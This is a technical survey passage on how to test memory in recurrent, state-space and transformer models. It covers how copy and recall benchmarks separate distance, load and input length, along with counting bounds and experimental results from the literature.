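An item's position in the sequence can matter a good deal. Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to read ten random numbers and output one of them, such as the third from the end, with a separate network for each position. Networks with two cells could output the last number, the one before it, or the tenth from last, which was the most distant. The tenth from last always came first, so the network could store it and ignore everything that followed. Anyone who tested only the two ends of the range would have concluded that distance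 made no difference.

The load often grows with distance too. In the copy tests of DiPietro and colleagues, the string was always a tenth as long as the delay, so it grew from 5 symbols to 40, and the load from about 17 bits to 133. They kept this proportion fixed so that a network that outputs only blanks, and so gets only the symbols wrong, would have the same error rate at every delay (one in twelve). Scoring only the symbols would also have kept that network's error rate constant, without tying load to distance.

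As the delay grew, the LSTM and a simple recurrent network could no longer learn the task. The longer delay, the longer string or both may have caused the failure. The two changes together hardly affected the paper's own design, which has direct links to states 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps back, so its success is easier to interpret than the failures.

Load and distance also rise together whenever the string to be copied fills the input. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) asks models to reproduce a random sequence in reverse and reports results by sequence length, so a longer test requires the model to remember more tokens over longer distances.

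Some systems, such as the clock-like network that Henaff and colleagues built by hand, are sensitive to load but hardly at all to distance. In their experiments, the network's success depended on the length of the string and the size of the alphabet but not strongly on the delay. If the network were rebuilt for each delay, a distance sweep would be more or less flat, however close the load was to the network's limit.

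Longer filler can also contain more distractors. In the recall task of *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a model must find the value paired with a given key, and the filler consists of random symbols from the same vocabulary as the keys and values. With a vocabulary of 1,000, a given key will appear by chance about once in 1,000 filler tokens, or ten times in 10,000. A special marker precedes each real pair, so the task is still solvable, but the model has more false matches to reject as the input grows. The experimenter can at least hold the number of pairs constant, because it is set separately from the total length.

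*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested how similar-looking text affects copying when input length is held fixed. Each test string was a short sequence of two symbols repeated many times, with some symbols flipped at random so the copies differed. Strings with more repeats were harder for the models to copy. A plausible reason is that a model finds its place in the original by searching for the symbols it has just written. If those symbols occur in twenty places, it must identify which one comes next. A sweep that lengthens such a string adds repeats along with distance, so accuracy would fall even if distance had no harmful effect.

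### Blank and informative filler

A thousand blanks and a thousand random numbers are the same distance, but they are not equally hard to remember across. Tallec and Ollivier explain why with a simplified gated network:

$$\text{new state} = (1 - g) \times \text{old state} + g \times \text{new content}$$

The network computes the new content from the input and the old state, and the gate g, between 0 and 1, also depends on the input. If g is 0 for a blank, the state doesn't change, even after a thousand blanks. If g is 0.0001 instead, about 90% of the state's content is left after a thousand blanks. Because all blanks look alike, the network only has to learn one rule, which is to keep g near 0 when the input is a blank.

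To test this, they inserted blanks between the characters of a random sequence and trained networks of 64 units to output the previous character whenever a new one arrived. The gated network solved the task with every amount of padding they tried, whether the number of blanks was fixed or random. A network with a constant gate solved it only when the number of blanks was fixed. A network with no gate did much worse than the gated one once the padding was moderate.

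Illium and colleagues used the opposite kind of filler. In their main experiment, each list had between 10 and 15 random numbers, and the input didn't indicate which would be the last. To output the fifth number from the end, the network therefore had to keep the latest five at every step. Always answering 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25, which was the memoryless baseline. A simple recurrent network with five cells learned to reproduce any of the last five numbers. On the sixth to eighth from the end, its error stuck at around 0.15, so it had kept some information. On the ninth and tenth, most runs were at the baseline.

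Illium and colleagues found that a one-layer network with n cells could generally reach back n steps. LSTMs did somewhat worse, possibly because they needed more training. Each number in the list adds to what the network has to hold, so the limit looks more like one on how much it can hold than on how far back it can reach. This fits with evidence that the same family of models can copy strings across hundreds of blanks.

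Most filler falls between these extremes. Ordinary prose contains information, but the model can learn that the question will not be about any of it. Ignoring the filler is harder when the model cannot easily tell it from the source. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) sets the noise level separately from sequence length, which is a good way to test this.

Repetitive filler is hard for some models. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) describes a layer that stores information by fitting a regression to the tokens it has seen. In one standard needle test, 19 out of 20 words may repeat more than 10,000 times while the answer appears once. The regression gives the repeated words too much weight, which hurts retrieval. A gated network could learn to skip those words. A sweep with only one type of filler may therefore rank two designs in an order that another type would reverse.

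### Three ways to train for a sweep

**The experimenter can train a separate model for each distance**, one at 100 tokens, another at 200, and so on, as DiPietro and colleagues did. A good score at every distance shows that the design can learn each one, given training data at that distance. It doesn't show that any single model can handle them all, because a network can succeed by learning only one delay, as the clock-like solution does. When the score drops, it's hard to tell whether the model couldn't hold the information or couldn't learn to, since training gets harder on longer sequences.

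**One model trained on mixed distances** can't rely on fixed timing, because the distance varies from example to example and the same weights have to work across the range. This design is closest to what people usually mean when they say a model handles distances up to some limit. But the results need to be reported separately for each distance. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) trains and tests copying on strings of 1 to 20 items, with every length equally likely. In such a test, a model that always failed at length 20 and succeeded at all other lengths would still average 95%.

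In a **length extrapolation** sweep, the model trains on short inputs and is tested on longer ones. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* trains models on a recall task at 256 tokens and tests them at up to eight times that length, and *MDN* (2026) uses nearly the same range. Gu and Dao also report that Mamba extrapolates to a million tokens. Success is impressive because the model must have learned a rule that doesn't depend on the lengths it saw. Failure is weaker evidence about distance, since the model may have trouble with unfamiliar positions, or its state may drift into values that never came up in training. If the score recovers after training on longer inputs, the design could already carry the information.

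An extrapolation test by Tallec and Ollivier shows why the steepness of a curve is a poor basis for comparison. They stretched random sequences by repeating each character, up to 50 times in training and far more in testing. The gated network did best overall, but its accuracy fell quickly once the stretching was eight to ten times greater than in training. The network without gates had a flatter curve, but its accuracy had less room to fall because it had never reached 80%, even within the training range.

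The choice of test length can also change which model scores higher. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports recall results for two models with fixed-size states, Gated DeltaNet and GLA. Both score 100% at 512 tokens. At 2,048, Gated DeltaNet is barely ahead, 90.9% to 90.2%, but at 4,096 GLA leads, 49.1% to 41.9%. A paper that stopped at 2,048 could have reported either a tie or a narrow win for Gated DeltaNet, even though it does worse at 4,096.

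The distinction between these regimes still matters for models trained on a huge amount of text. *Born a Transformer* (2025) found that pretraining strengthens some retrieval abilities of transformers but doesn't overcome their basic limits in generalising to longer inputs.

Nearly all extrapolation tests lengthen the distance and the input together. A more informative design would train on 8,000-token inputs in which the distance never exceeds 500, then test at a distance of 4,000 in inputs of the same length. The model would have seen every position before, and only the distance would be new.

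### One average over many distances

A single copy test can contain thousands of different distances. Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues (2022), in *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR*, trained an attention model on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Each sequence consisted of a start marker, 65,535 random bytes, the same bytes "mirrored", and an end marker. The model predicted the second half of 12 new sequences, 786,432 tokens in all, without error.

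"Mirrored" could mean repeated in the same order or reversed. The paper gives the maximum copy distance as 2¹⁷ − 2, or 131,070 tokens. In a same-order copy, every byte would reappear 65,535 positions after the original, only half as far. The stated figure fits a reversed copy, in which the last byte of the first half comes up again immediately and the first byte comes up at the very end. (By a strict count, 131,068 tokens lie between the two occurrences of the first byte, but that depends only on how one counts the ends.)

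In a reversed copy, the distances are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to the maximum. About half of the bytes cross fewer than 65,535 tokens, and just under a quarter cross more than 100,000. A perfect score means the model got even the farthest bytes right, but any lower score doesn't show at which distances the model failed. An accuracy of 76%, for example, could come from a model that is right about three quarters of the time at every distance, or from one that is perfect up to 100,000 tokens and useless after that.

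The solution is to split the score by distance. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) comes close by reporting accuracy for each quarter of the output. When a string of 1,000 characters is reversed, the first quarter covers distances of 0 to 498 and the last covers 1,500 to 1,998. The paper classes reversal as a long-range task and plain copying as mainly local. This is questionable because every character in a plain copy has to cross about the length of the string, which is also the average distance in a reversal.

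Hawthorne and colleagues' result is strong evidence that the model can learn to read individual tokens from more than 100,000 positions back. But every sequence had the same length, so the answer for each output position was always at the same place in the input. The model could have learned those fixed places without learning to find a byte from its surrounding context. Strings of varying length would have tested whether it had.

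Their experiments also show that small changes in training can turn success into failure. On a shorter version with 8,192 tokens, a model trained on 128 sequences at a time reached 100%. With 64 at a time, it scored below 1%, close to the chance level of 0.4% for bytes. When they kept 64 sequences but doubled the number of tokens the model learned to predict in each, it succeeded again. The distances were the same in all three runs. Evaluators should therefore try a longer or larger training run before attributing a low score in one cell of a sweep to distance.

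### A small grid

An invented example shows how to separate the three quantities. A model reads a string of letters drawn from a set of eight, then some prose, and must reproduce the string in order. The score is the share of letters it gets right, so chance is 12.5%. Every test uses the same model weights, the prose contains no other strings of this kind, and each cell has enough trials to distinguish a difference of two percentage points from noise. In the first tests, the string has four letters, or 12 bits.

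| Distance | 2,000 tokens in total | 8,000 tokens in total | 32,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 97% | 71% |
| 1,900 | 97% | 96% | 70% |
| 7,900 | – | 95% | 70% |
| 31,900 | – | – | 68% |

An ordinary sweep, which puts the string near the start and adds prose after it, would cover only the lowest score in each column (97%, 95% and 68%). A reader would naturally conclude that the model loses the string somewhere between 7,900 and 31,900 tokens.

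The rest of the table rules this out. In the last column, making the distance 64 times longer lowers the score by only three points. In the top row, the distance stays at 500, but the score still falls from 98% to 71% as the input grows. The model therefore struggles with long inputs even when the string is close to the question. If the training data stopped at 8,000 tokens, the obvious next step is to train on longer inputs. The string's position also changes within each column, but the scores barely move, so position probably doesn't matter much either, unless its effect happens to cancel that of distance.

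Next, the load varies while the total length stays at 8,000. Longer strings replace some of the prose, which keeps the distance the same for every letter.

| Length of string | Distance 1,900 | Distance 7,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 96% | 95% |
| 16 letters | 96% | 95% |
| 64 letters | 56% | 34% |

Suppose that the model remembers k of the 64 letters and guesses the others. Its expected score is

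$$\frac{k + (64 - k)/8}{64}$$

which is 56% for k = 32 and 34% for k = 16. On this reading, the model can carry about 32 letters, or 96 bits, across 1,900 tokens, but only half as much across 7,900. So distance does matter to this model after all. The first table couldn't show it, because four letters fit easily within either limit.

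## What is proved about memory size and copying

The model in the invented grid could carry about 96 bits across 1,900 tokens. Any model with a fixed-size state has such a limit, and a short counting argument gives an upper bound on it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that bound for recurrent and state-space models in general, and also proved that a small transformer can copy very long strings. Both proofs concern what some setting of the weights could do. The proofs don't establish whether training finds that setting, which probably explains most of the gap they then measured between the two kinds of model.

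### The counting bound

Take a string of L symbols, each drawn at random from an alphabet of size A. There are A^L possible strings, all equally likely, while a state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. Once the model has read the string and the signal to copy, the state determines everything it writes. The state fixes the first output symbol, the state and that symbol fix the next state, and so on. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it gives both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. So it can copy at most 2^b strings, and

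$$\text{share of strings copied exactly} \le \frac{2^b}{A^L}$$

Copying every string therefore requires

$$b \ge L \log_2 A$$

A state that is ten bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024.

A state that is a 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 × 16 = 262,144 bits. A random letter from an alphabet of 26 takes log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, so the state can hold at most about 55,800 letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each random token takes 15.6 bits and the limit is about 16,800 tokens.

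The bound depends on the number of bits to be copied and is the same whether the string is followed by ten blanks or ten million. The 30 bits of the standard copy task would fit into two 16-bit numbers, so an LSTM that gets stuck at the memoryless baseline with a delay of 500 can't be failing for lack of memory capacity.

The bound also applies only to exact match. A model that can store only half of a long string could still get about half the letters right.

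Adding layers raises the limit only by the size of their states. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that a stack of state-space layers is equivalent to a single layer whose state has as many bits as all their states combined.

The argument assumes that the model reads the string once and can store it only in its state. A model that can reopen a file, for example, doesn't need to hold the file in its state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that state-space models can't solve generation tasks that keep growing in length, but that interactive access to external tools can remove this limit.

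### How a transformer can copy

The bound does not apply to full attention, because its store of keys and values grows with the input. The model still has to find the right place in that store at every step. The construction in *Repeat After Me* does this by searching the original for the last n tokens it has written, then copying the token that follows them.

Suppose the original is D A C A B and the model has written D A so far. If it searches the original for only the last letter it wrote, it finds A twice, followed once by C and once by B. If it searches for the last two letters, it finds D A once, followed by C.

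Two layers are enough. In the first, each attention head averages a different number of the most recent tokens. Three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, leaves the token two steps back. By combining heads in this way, the layer gives every position a key made of the n tokens before it, and gives the current position a query made of the last n tokens.

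The second layer compares the query with all the keys. A full match scores n, and any other fragment scores at least 1/d less, where d is the size of a token's vector. Multiplying the scores by a large constant turns this small difference into nearly all of the attention weight, so the layer outputs the token that follows the match. (The first n tokens have too little before them to match, so the construction finds them by their position after the start marker instead.)

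The method can fail only if the original contains the same n tokens twice. For random strings, Jelassi and colleagues showed that

$$\text{probability of a repeat} < \frac{L^2}{A^n}$$

With 1,000 random letters, this is 8.4% for n = 5 and 0.3% for n = 6. With a million letters, n = 10 is enough to keep it below 1%. The network's width only has to grow in proportion to n, so a slightly wider transformer can copy a much longer string.

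Trained transformers seem to copy in a similar way. Jelassi and colleagues tested one that had learned to copy on random strings containing a planted duplicate fragment. Duplicates of up to four tokens made little difference, but longer ones lowered accuracy. The model's scores matched those of an error-free program that copies by searching for the last five tokens. A transformer that copies random strings perfectly may therefore fail on a contract full of repeated clauses, even at the same distance.

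### Training models to copy from scratch

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters each to copy strings of random letters. They also trained an LSTM of about 40 million parameters, the largest they could get to train. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task. The LSTM did learn to copy strings of up to 30 letters, but the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as it did and a tenth as many as Mamba.

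They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all copied them perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. The best transformer copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 letters. It used Hard-ALiBi, a scheme from the paper's proof, in which some heads see only the last few tokens and the others see everything.

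The counting bound is too loose to explain why Mamba failed soon after 50 letters. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* counts the bits in a state-space model's state as layers × state size × width × precision. Mamba had 24 layers, a state size of 32 and a width of 1,024, so its state held 786,432 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could store about 2.7 million random letters. Even a thousandth of that capacity would hold 2,700 letters. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have room for the whole input and still not learn to store it.

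Their lookup experiments are better evidence that load matters. The model receives a random string and a short fragment of it, and must output what follows the fragment in the string. If the fragment comes after the string, a fixed-size state has to store nearly the whole string, because the fragment could come from any part of it. If the fragment comes first, the model can match it against the string as it reads and store only the few tokens that follow. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba and the LSTM did badly on longer strings when the fragment came last. When it came first, they remained perfectly accurate as the strings grew, and beat two of the three transformers. The same models can therefore appear to have a long or short memory, depending on whether the fragment comes before or after the string.

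### Copying and lookup in pretrained models

Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia models, which are transformers, with pretrained Mamba models, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same collection of text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting that text.

In one test, the prompt contained two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words of each passage, which makes it harder to compress, lowered Mamba's scores more than Pythia's. The largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled passages of length 300 correctly.

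Shuffling increases the information the state must hold without changing the distance, so this result is consistent with a limited state. It also shows why a bound for random strings is a poor guide to real text. If a passage compresses to a quarter of the bits that random letters would need, the same state could in principle hold four times as much text. But compressibility doesn't fully explain the result, because shuffled words are also unlike anything in the training data. Random letters are the hardest strings to compress, yet the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia copied them almost perfectly and did worse on shuffled words.

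Another test used an invented phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777". The model saw the whole book and two example questions, then had to give the number for a randomly chosen name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, which has nearly seven times as many parameters.

Seventy random ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which would fit in 146 values of 16 bits each. The names add to this, but the total is still tiny compared with the state of a large Mamba. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of storing the information in a fixed-size state. That may accurately describe what these models learned, but the theorem doesn't imply it, and a differently trained model of the same size might do much better.

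The pattern was similar on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The 2.8-billion-parameter models scored about the same on short paragraphs, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer. This evidence is weaker because there were only 50 questions at each length.

### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Recurrent networks often fail to learn tasks for which they have plenty of room, and the vanishing gradient of the single tanh neuron is one example of the reason. More generally, for a unit whose state follows h_t = f(w·h_{t−1} + x_t), the chain rule gives the effect of an early state on the state T steps later:

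$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_0} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w\, f'(w h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_0}\right| \le \lambda^T$$

Here λ is the size of the largest factor (each was about 0.62 for the tanh neuron at rest). If all the factors are larger than 1, the product explodes instead.

*Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) analyses how the error signal shrinks in networks with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Each step back in time multiplies the signal by the weight times the slope, so this factor is below 1 unless the weight is at least 4. With a weight of 1, ten steps shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. Very large weights don't help, because they push the units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate doesn't help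 either, because it enlarges the signals from recent and distant items equally, so the recent ones still dominate.

In his experiment, each sequence began with one of two symbols, continued with a fixed series of others, and ended with the first symbol again, so the network had to store only a single bit. One standard training method succeeded in 22 to 78% of trials at a delay of 4, depending on the learning rate, and in none at a delay of 10, even after five million sequences. The LSTM, which has a path along which the signal doesn't shrink, learned a delay of 100 in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences.

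*State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* describes truncated backpropagation, which saves computation by limiting how far back the training signal travels. If the limit is 200 steps, a network gets no direct signal to store something it will need 500 steps later.

Even a strong gradient shows only which small change to the weights would help now, and the path to a good solution may pass through regions where hardly any small change helps. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) found such "no-learning zones" in recurrent networks trained on short-term memory tasks. At high learning rates, gradients stayed small even when averaged over all of training. At other settings, the networks often improved abruptly, as a unitary network did on the copy task at T = 2000.

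*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that these models succeed at copying and recall only within an extremely narrow range of learning rates. Jelassi and colleagues tried three learning rates for Mamba and the LSTM, so they could have missed this range. Their finding still stands, because being hard to train is a real disadvantage, but attributing the measured gap to the architecture itself is risky.

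*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) goes further and conjectures that whenever the load fits into the state, apparent retrieval failures come from gaps in the training data. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the paper's own training scheme had not yet worked at lengths of 256 or more. But it is easy to test by adding training examples at the distances and loads where a model fails.

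### Rounding, repetition and knowing when to stop

Copying can fail even when the load of the string is almost nothing. To copy 300 b's, a model needs to know only the letter and the count. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Qwen3.5 in *Copying Under Repetition*, and it answered with 79,984 characters. They found that frontier models that copied random letters almost perfectly often stopped too early or ran on when the text contained long runs of one letter. Searching for the last few letters can't help a model find its place in a run, because every place in the run looks the same.

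Some transformers provably can't copy a long enough run of one repeated letter, however wide they are. The proof covers models whose only information about position is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. It also assumes that the computer adds up the attention terms from left to right with limited precision. In common 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding more ones in turn changes nothing. Similarly, once a run of b's is long enough, another b leaves the model's prediction unchanged. If the model correctly writes the last b, it then writes another and never stops.

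With exact arithmetic, the attention weights could still reflect the length of the run. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other ways of adding, so it may not explain what happened to Qwen3.5. But the proof shows how a real model can lack an ability that was proved without accounting for rounding.

They also found a way to avoid the problem, using a method similar to the clock solution to the copy task. The first layer of their two-layer transformer marks each token with its distance from the start of the string by rotating the content that attention returns. The distance is represented by its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders, so the model can look up the next token by position, whatever the text contains.

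This model was trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and made no errors in that range. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, it copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings exactly, though with teacher forcing. Just past 5,005 letters, its accuracy on random strings collapsed. A sweep that stopped at 5,000 would have suggested that the model had learned a rule that works at any length.

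When the same rotations were moved to the queries and keys, where most transformers encode position, the model copied none of the 2,000-letter strings exactly. On strings of one letter repeated 2,000 times, it got every letter right but never ended the string. Five standard designs with more layers also did badly near 2,000 letters, each averaging below 26% on strings of one repeated letter.

A counting bound also applies to transformers with finite precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt of m vectors with d numbers each. If those numbers lie between −r and r and the model can't distinguish values closer than ε, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts and therefore produce at most that many outputs. The maximum length at which it can produce every possible sequence, given the right prompt, therefore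 grows at most in proportion to m.

One test of this froze a model and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make it write a given text. The maximum length of text it could write grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and was greater for passages from books than for random tokens. The basic bound was 8 to 20 times higher than the measured rate, which is fairly close for an argument that does not take training into account.

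Their second theorem sets a limit that holds however long the prompt is, under a stronger assumption about precision. To illustrate it, they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy fell abruptly on longer ones. This result only weakly supports the theorem, because for vectors of 1,000 numbers the limit is a token count with about 300 digits, even at extremely coarse precision. The theorem can't explain a failure soon after 50 tokens, which looks more like ordinary trouble with length extrapolation.

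### Models that mix attention with a fixed-size state

Recent proofs show that a model with both mechanisms can do more than one with either alone. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, a single full-attention layer is enough to overcome the limit of a fixed-size state, at least up to that layer's effective capacity. Adding sliding-window layers instead extends exact recall only to the tokens inside the window.

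*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task that requires both mechanisms for a different reason. The model must follow a pointer through a series of rearrangements and then report the item the pointer ends on. Recurrent layers are good at following the pointer, and attention is good at looking up the item. The paper proves that a mixed model can solve the task with the layers in either order, that recurrent networks with limited precision can't, and that transformers can't if a standard conjecture about circuits is true.

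For sliding-window attention, the bounds do depend on distance. In Cooper and colleagues' version of selective copying, the model must output the token that is a given number of places before the end of the input. The last number in the input gives that count, and it may itself be far back. They proved that the windows of a pure attention model must together be about as long as the input. A pure state-space model needs a state large enough to hold all the tokens that the number could refer to. A model with a state-space layer followed by an attention layer needs neither, because the first layer can carry the number forward and the second can then look back by that amount. When trained, such models reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 parameters, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. With the two layers swapped, the mixed model did no better than the pure ones.

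A different task reverses the preferred layer order. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an input with a list of m − 1 items, followed by a number that selects one of them and a long stretch of blanks. If attention comes first, it can look up the item as soon as the number arrives, and the state has to carry only that item across the blanks. If the state-space layer comes first and the attention window doesn't reach back to the list, the state has to store the whole list before the number arrives. The amount of information the state must carry across the blanks therefore depends on how much of the task the model can do before they begin.

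A related task was tested on all 16 four-layer models that can be built from attention and state-space layers, with attention limited to short windows. In the 11 models with an attention layer somewhere before a state-space layer, every run had a perfect score. For the other five, the best run's score ranged from 12.5% with only state-space layers to 87.1% with only attention layers.

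## Recall tasks with many keys

The standard copy task never requires a model to forget anything, whereas someone reading a long lease has to remember the tenant's name but can forget most of the rest. Designers of recent sequence models therefore use tasks in which the model must choose what to store, or find one stored item among many.

A model can also solve plain copying by tracking time alone, as Gu and Dao point out and as the clock-like network did.

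### Selective copying, induction and associative recall

**Selective copying** removes this shortcut by scattering the symbols among the blanks at random:

```
input    . B . . F . A . . ! . . .
output   . . . . . . . . . . B F A
```

Here B comes out nine steps after it went in, F after seven and A after six. The gaps will be different in the next example, so the model can't solve the task by copying with a fixed delay. It has to store the letters and skip the blanks.

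In the **induction task**, the model must complete a pair it saw earlier in the input. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the model should follow the next "Harry" with "Potter".

**Associative recall** uses a list of key-value pairs. In the older version, the input ends with a single question. *Rotational Unit of Memory* (2017), for example, uses strings such as "a1s2d3f4g5??d", to which the answer is 3. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced a version with several queries:

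```
input    A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2   A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?
answers                          4   6   1   2   3
```

The number of key-value pairs determines how much information the model must store, regardless of distance. Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each token carries up to 13 bits and each pair up to 26. Storing 64 pairs therefore takes up to 1,664 bits, compared with 30 bits for the standard copy task.

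### One item across a million tokens

Gu and Dao tested selective copying on sequences of 4,096 tokens with 16 symbols to copy. S4, an earlier state-space model that applies the same matrices at every step, scored 18.3%. Letting the matrices depend on the incoming token raised the score to 97.0%, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8%. Mamba with an S4 layer scored only 56.4%, so making the matrices depend on the token accounts for most of the gain.

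The induction task tested two-layer models, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, at lengths up to 1,048,576. Mamba, with 74,000 parameters, had perfect accuracy at every length. The best of three transformers fell from 99.6% accuracy at 512 tokens to 7.0% at 4,096, close to the chance level of 6.25%.

The task had a vocabulary of only 16 symbols, so an ordinary symbol would appear about 16 times in 256 positions, followed by different symbols. The question therefore has one right answer only if the key is a special symbol that never appears in the filler. So the model has to store only one token, at most 4 bits, and can use the key to tell exactly when that token is coming.

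Gu and Dao show that Mamba's update, in its simplest form, is the gated formula that explained earlier why blank filler is easy to ignore. To keep 90% of its content for a million steps, the gate must average about one ten-millionth. Mamba evidently learned something equivalent by training on sequences of 256 tokens. This is a remarkable result about distance, but it doesn't show that Mamba can hold many items, or hold one when the surrounding text competes with it.

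### Recurrent models on inputs longer than those in training

Larger Mamba models trained on ordinary text were much less robust. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, hid a five-digit passkey in long, repetitive text. All but the smallest Mamba-2 model found it almost every time in inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, but did badly or failed completely beyond 16,000. They failed even when the passkey was very close to the question, so the distance between the two can't be the cause.

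Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to a failure to forget. The state is a weighted sum of what each token has added, so looking up one item also returns a little of the others. In one layer, some parts of the state still held over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. When they weakened this retention without retraining the model, the loss on long inputs fell. They also found that a model with a larger state needs longer training texts to learn to forget, because it can do well on short ones by keeping everything.

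With longer training, a Mamba-2 model of 370 million parameters retrieved the passkey almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. The maximum length for reliable retrieval seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the state. The exponential fit is close, but it has three free constants and covers at most six model sizes. Chen and colleagues explain that repetitive filler adds almost no information as it gets longer, so the result shouldn't carry over to 256,000 tokens of varied text.

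Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer a related explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. Training always starts from an empty state and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the model never encounters the states that longer inputs produce. To fix this, they start some training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens predicted text well up to 128,000 tokens. Starting from random noise did little for the larger models, which supports their view that the starting states have to be realistic.

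The architecture and state size were the same before and after the fix, so the original breakdown came from how the models were trained. Before the fix, the earliest tokens had an unusually large effect on the models' predictions, and this was part of the problem, so measuring memory by influence can be misleading.

The remedy helped much less with copying. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained small Mamba-2 models on strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested them on strings of 300, where the remedy raised character accuracy from 27% to 47%. But a larger model that they fine-tuned on 2,048 tokens with a similar remedy was perfect on the passkey test at 256,000. That test requires carrying only five digits past repetitive text, which is evidently a different skill from carrying 300 arbitrary tokens.

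### Does recall predict performance on real text?

Arora and colleagues set out to explain why gated convolutions, which mix tokens using filters that don't change with the input, were worse than attention at predicting text even though they could solve the older, single-query recall task perfectly. The older task was therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts text.

To find the source of the gap, they picked out tokens that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the same input, such as the second "Potter" after "Harry". They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could know those by heart. The remaining recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. Their share of the gap is

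$$\frac{\text{loss gap on recall tokens} \times \text{share of tokens}}{\text{loss gap on all tokens}}$$

Hyena, a gated convolution with 158 million parameters, had a loss on recall tokens 0.84 higher than that of a transformer with 125 million. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, so they added 0.054 to the difference in average loss. The overall gap was slightly smaller, at 0.052, because Hyena was marginally better on the other tokens. Across designs, recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap with the transformer, ranging from about 40% for convolutions without gates to 100% for Hyena and another design, RWKV, at that size. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena with 1.4 billion.

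The multi-query task reproduced this weakness. Two-layer transformers with a width of 64 (numbers per token) solved it at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

Arora and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by adding attention to three layers of a convolutional model and applying it only to tokens that had occurred before. In a model of about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, while applying attention to randomly chosen tokens closed none of it. In the smaller model, random attention closed about a third of the gap, so some of the benefit there came from having any attention at all. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that poor recall caused most of the gap.

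The 82% figure is weaker evidence about long-range dependencies because it pools repeats at every distance, and many names recur within a sentence or two. *Memory by Design* (2026) separates results by distance. It tested recurrent models on the multi-query task and on rare pairs that recurred within 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text. Its own design outperformed the models it was built from, including at the longer distances, but attention still performed best on real text.

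A recall score does not predict a model's average loss either. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a hard version of the recall task, with keys of four tokens and values of eight. Pythia, a transformer, scored 99.99%, and a Mamba of similar size scored less than 5%. Yet Mamba was slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 40.5 against 40.9. Adding a new module to Mamba raised its recall score to 80.5% and improved its perplexity to 38.9, but accuracy on three common-sense benchmarks rose by less than half a point on each. Recall scores help predict how a model will handle repeated names and phrases, but not how good it is overall.

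### Learning rate, width and depth

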